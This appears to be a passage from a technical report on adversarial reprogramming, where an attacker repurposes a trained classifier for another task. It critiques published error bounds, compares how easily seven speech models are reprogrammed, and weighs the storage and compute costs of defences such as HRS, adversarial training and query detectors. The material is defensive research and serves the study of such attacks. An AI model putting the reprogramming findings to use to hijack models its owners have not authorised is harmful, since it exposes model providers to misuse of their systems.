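If high accuracy on the original task made a model reprogrammable, every effective defence would have to cost accuracy. A theorem by Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, seems to point in that direction. They reprogrammed models that recognise spoken words to classify other signals, such as heartbeats, and gave this upper bound:

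error on the new task ≤ ε + 2√K · W

Here K is the number of original classes, and ε is the model's error on its original task. This error is the average distance between the model's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so it can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. W is the Wasserstein distance between the class scores the model gives to reprogrammed inputs and to original ones, which is the smallest average distance you would have to move the first set of scores to turn it into the second.

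*Voice2Series* and the later survey *Model Reprogramming* (2022) both conclude that a better original model should help reprogramming. This suggests a trade-off for defenders, because reducing ε also lowers the upper bound on the attacker's error. However, the bound also depends on W, so it can't prove that a good model must be reprogrammable. A model could classify photographs perfectly and still give reprogrammed images scores unlike those of any photograph. W would then be large, and the bound would permit any error up to the maximum.

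The bound was also too loose to restrict the error in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Their main model recognised 35 words, and the average distance was 1.83 on an easier-to-compute measure that they used in place of W. With these values, the bound is about 22. The distance would have to fall to about 0.1 for the bound to drop below 1.41.

The theorem is also wrong as stated. Suppose the new task uses the model's own original images, in two classes, but a coin toss decides each label. Every program is equally useless, so the attacker loses nothing by leaving the images unchanged. The two sets of scores are then identical, so W is 0. If the model is perfect on its original task, ε is also 0. The bound therefore gives an error of zero, yet half the answers are wrong. It has no term for whether the old and new labels match. The proof also wrongly assumes that the class on which two outputs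 differ most is the same for every pair of inputs.

Ye and colleagues derive an upper bound that does include a term for mismatched labels. They point out that a small value guarantees that reprogramming can work well, while a large value is inconclusive. For models that return only a label, they also give an exact formula for the error that remains with the best available program and mapping, beyond what any classifier would make. It has two parts:

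- the loss when the model gives the same answer to inputs that need different labels
- the further loss when the attacker's choice of label mappings is restricted

Neither part includes accuracy on the original task. A model that gave the same answer to every digit, whatever the adversarial program, would resist reprogramming completely, however well it classified photographs. This wouldn't stop an attacker who could turn each digit into a convincing photograph of the matching class, but that attacker would already have classified the digits without the model.

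Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, call the *Voice2Series* bound rough and try to connect the two tasks more closely. They treat the reprogrammed model as a very wide network. Its training error then depends on a matrix that records how similarly the model responds to each pair of training examples when its trainable values change. The matrix's eigenvalues measure how easily training can fit different patterns of labels. From their formula, the training error lies between

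(σ / (σ + λ_max))² · E₀ and (σ / (σ + λ_min))² · E₀

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, σ is a constant that restrains the training, and E₀ is the error of a model that always outputs zeros. A large λ_min therefore guarantees a small training error.

Under further assumptions, Chung and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalues for the original and the new task are proportional, so a model with a large smallest eigenvalue on the original task is easy to reprogram. An accurate model can still have a small one if its original labels follow patterns that are easy to fit. The argument therefore doesn't show that resisting reprogramming must reduce accuracy, and it concerns training error, not accuracy on new data.

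The measurements in *Voice2Series* are more informative than the theory. The table gives seven models' accuracy on spoken words and their average accuracy on 30 other tasks after reprogramming.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on words (%) | Distance | Accuracy after reprogramming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 0.2 | 96.90 | 1.83 | 89.4 |
| Attention network with U-Net | 0.3 | 96.92 | 1.87 | 87.4 |
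| ResNet | 1 | 96.40 | 1.89 | 87.0 |
| Temporal convolution network | 1 | 96.93 | 1.90 | 86.2 |
| VGGish | 62 | 95.40 | 4.72 | 67.0 |
| VGGish, first trained on YouTube audio | 62 | 95.19 | 4.96 | 62.8 |
| OpenL3 | 4.7 | 92.34 | 5.31 | 60.3 |

The two VGGish networks recognised words almost as well as the first four models but were much harder to reprogram. Random guessing would average about 39% on these tasks, because 19 of the 30 have only two classes. Choosing the second VGGish network over the attention network would lower original accuracy by 1.7 points and reprogramming accuracy by 26.5 points. Under the DES formula, this choice would score about 14.

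This is a comparison of model designs, not a test of a defence. The models differ greatly in size, and an attacker who concentrated on VGGish might get better results. Englert and Lazić's work on untrained networks showed that a network can easily seem resistant when the search for a program is poor. Still, the results suggest that a more accurate model need not be easier to reprogram. The distance ranks all seven models in the order of their accuracy after reprogramming, but it can be calculated only once the program is finished, so a provider couldn't use it to choose a safe model in advance.

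### Training, storage and memory

HRS hardly affects clean accuracy, but storing its copies takes more space. The CIFAR-10 classifier has about 1.1 or 2.4 million weights, depending on how its filters treat the edges of the image. At four bytes per weight, one network takes 5 or 10 megabytes, and 30 copies take about 140 or 290. A billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight would grow from 2 gigabytes to 60. Reducing the number of upper channels would save little, because at least 94% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's weights are in the lower block.

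Training HRS with 30 × 30 channels takes 60 runs, but half of them adjust only the two small layers of the upper block, so the total computation is between 30 and 60 times that of training one network. Adversarial training needs no extra storage, but each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training against a ten-step attack therefore takes roughly 11 times as long as ordinary training.

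A query detector needs more memory as customers send more queries. Zheng and colleagues' detector stores 256 numbers per query, about one kilobyte, so a million queries take up about a gigabyte. Comparing a new query with all of them takes about 256 million multiplications. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to classify one image, so the search adds fairly little computation to running such a model.

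### Customers who reprogram honestly

Clean accuracy doesn't measure the loss to people who reprogram a model for legitimate purposes. In *Voice2Series*, the reprogrammed attention network averaged 89.4% accuracy over the 30 tasks, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier result on each task and 57.6% for retraining the same network. The comparison somewhat favours reprogramming, because Yang and colleagues report its best settings for each task. But the advantage could be large when data was scarce, as on one set of heartbeat recordings with 23 training examples, where reprogramming reached 96.7% and retraining did no better than guessing.

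A defence built into the network affects these customers as much as it affects attackers, because both use the model in the same way. Adversarial training changes the weights, so a customer who downloads the model can't switch the protection off. With HRS, the customer can keep a single path and reprogram it. A hosted service could make a similar exception by giving approved customers a fixed path while everyone else gets a random one. The service would then have to rely on its account controls to keep attackers out of the approved group.
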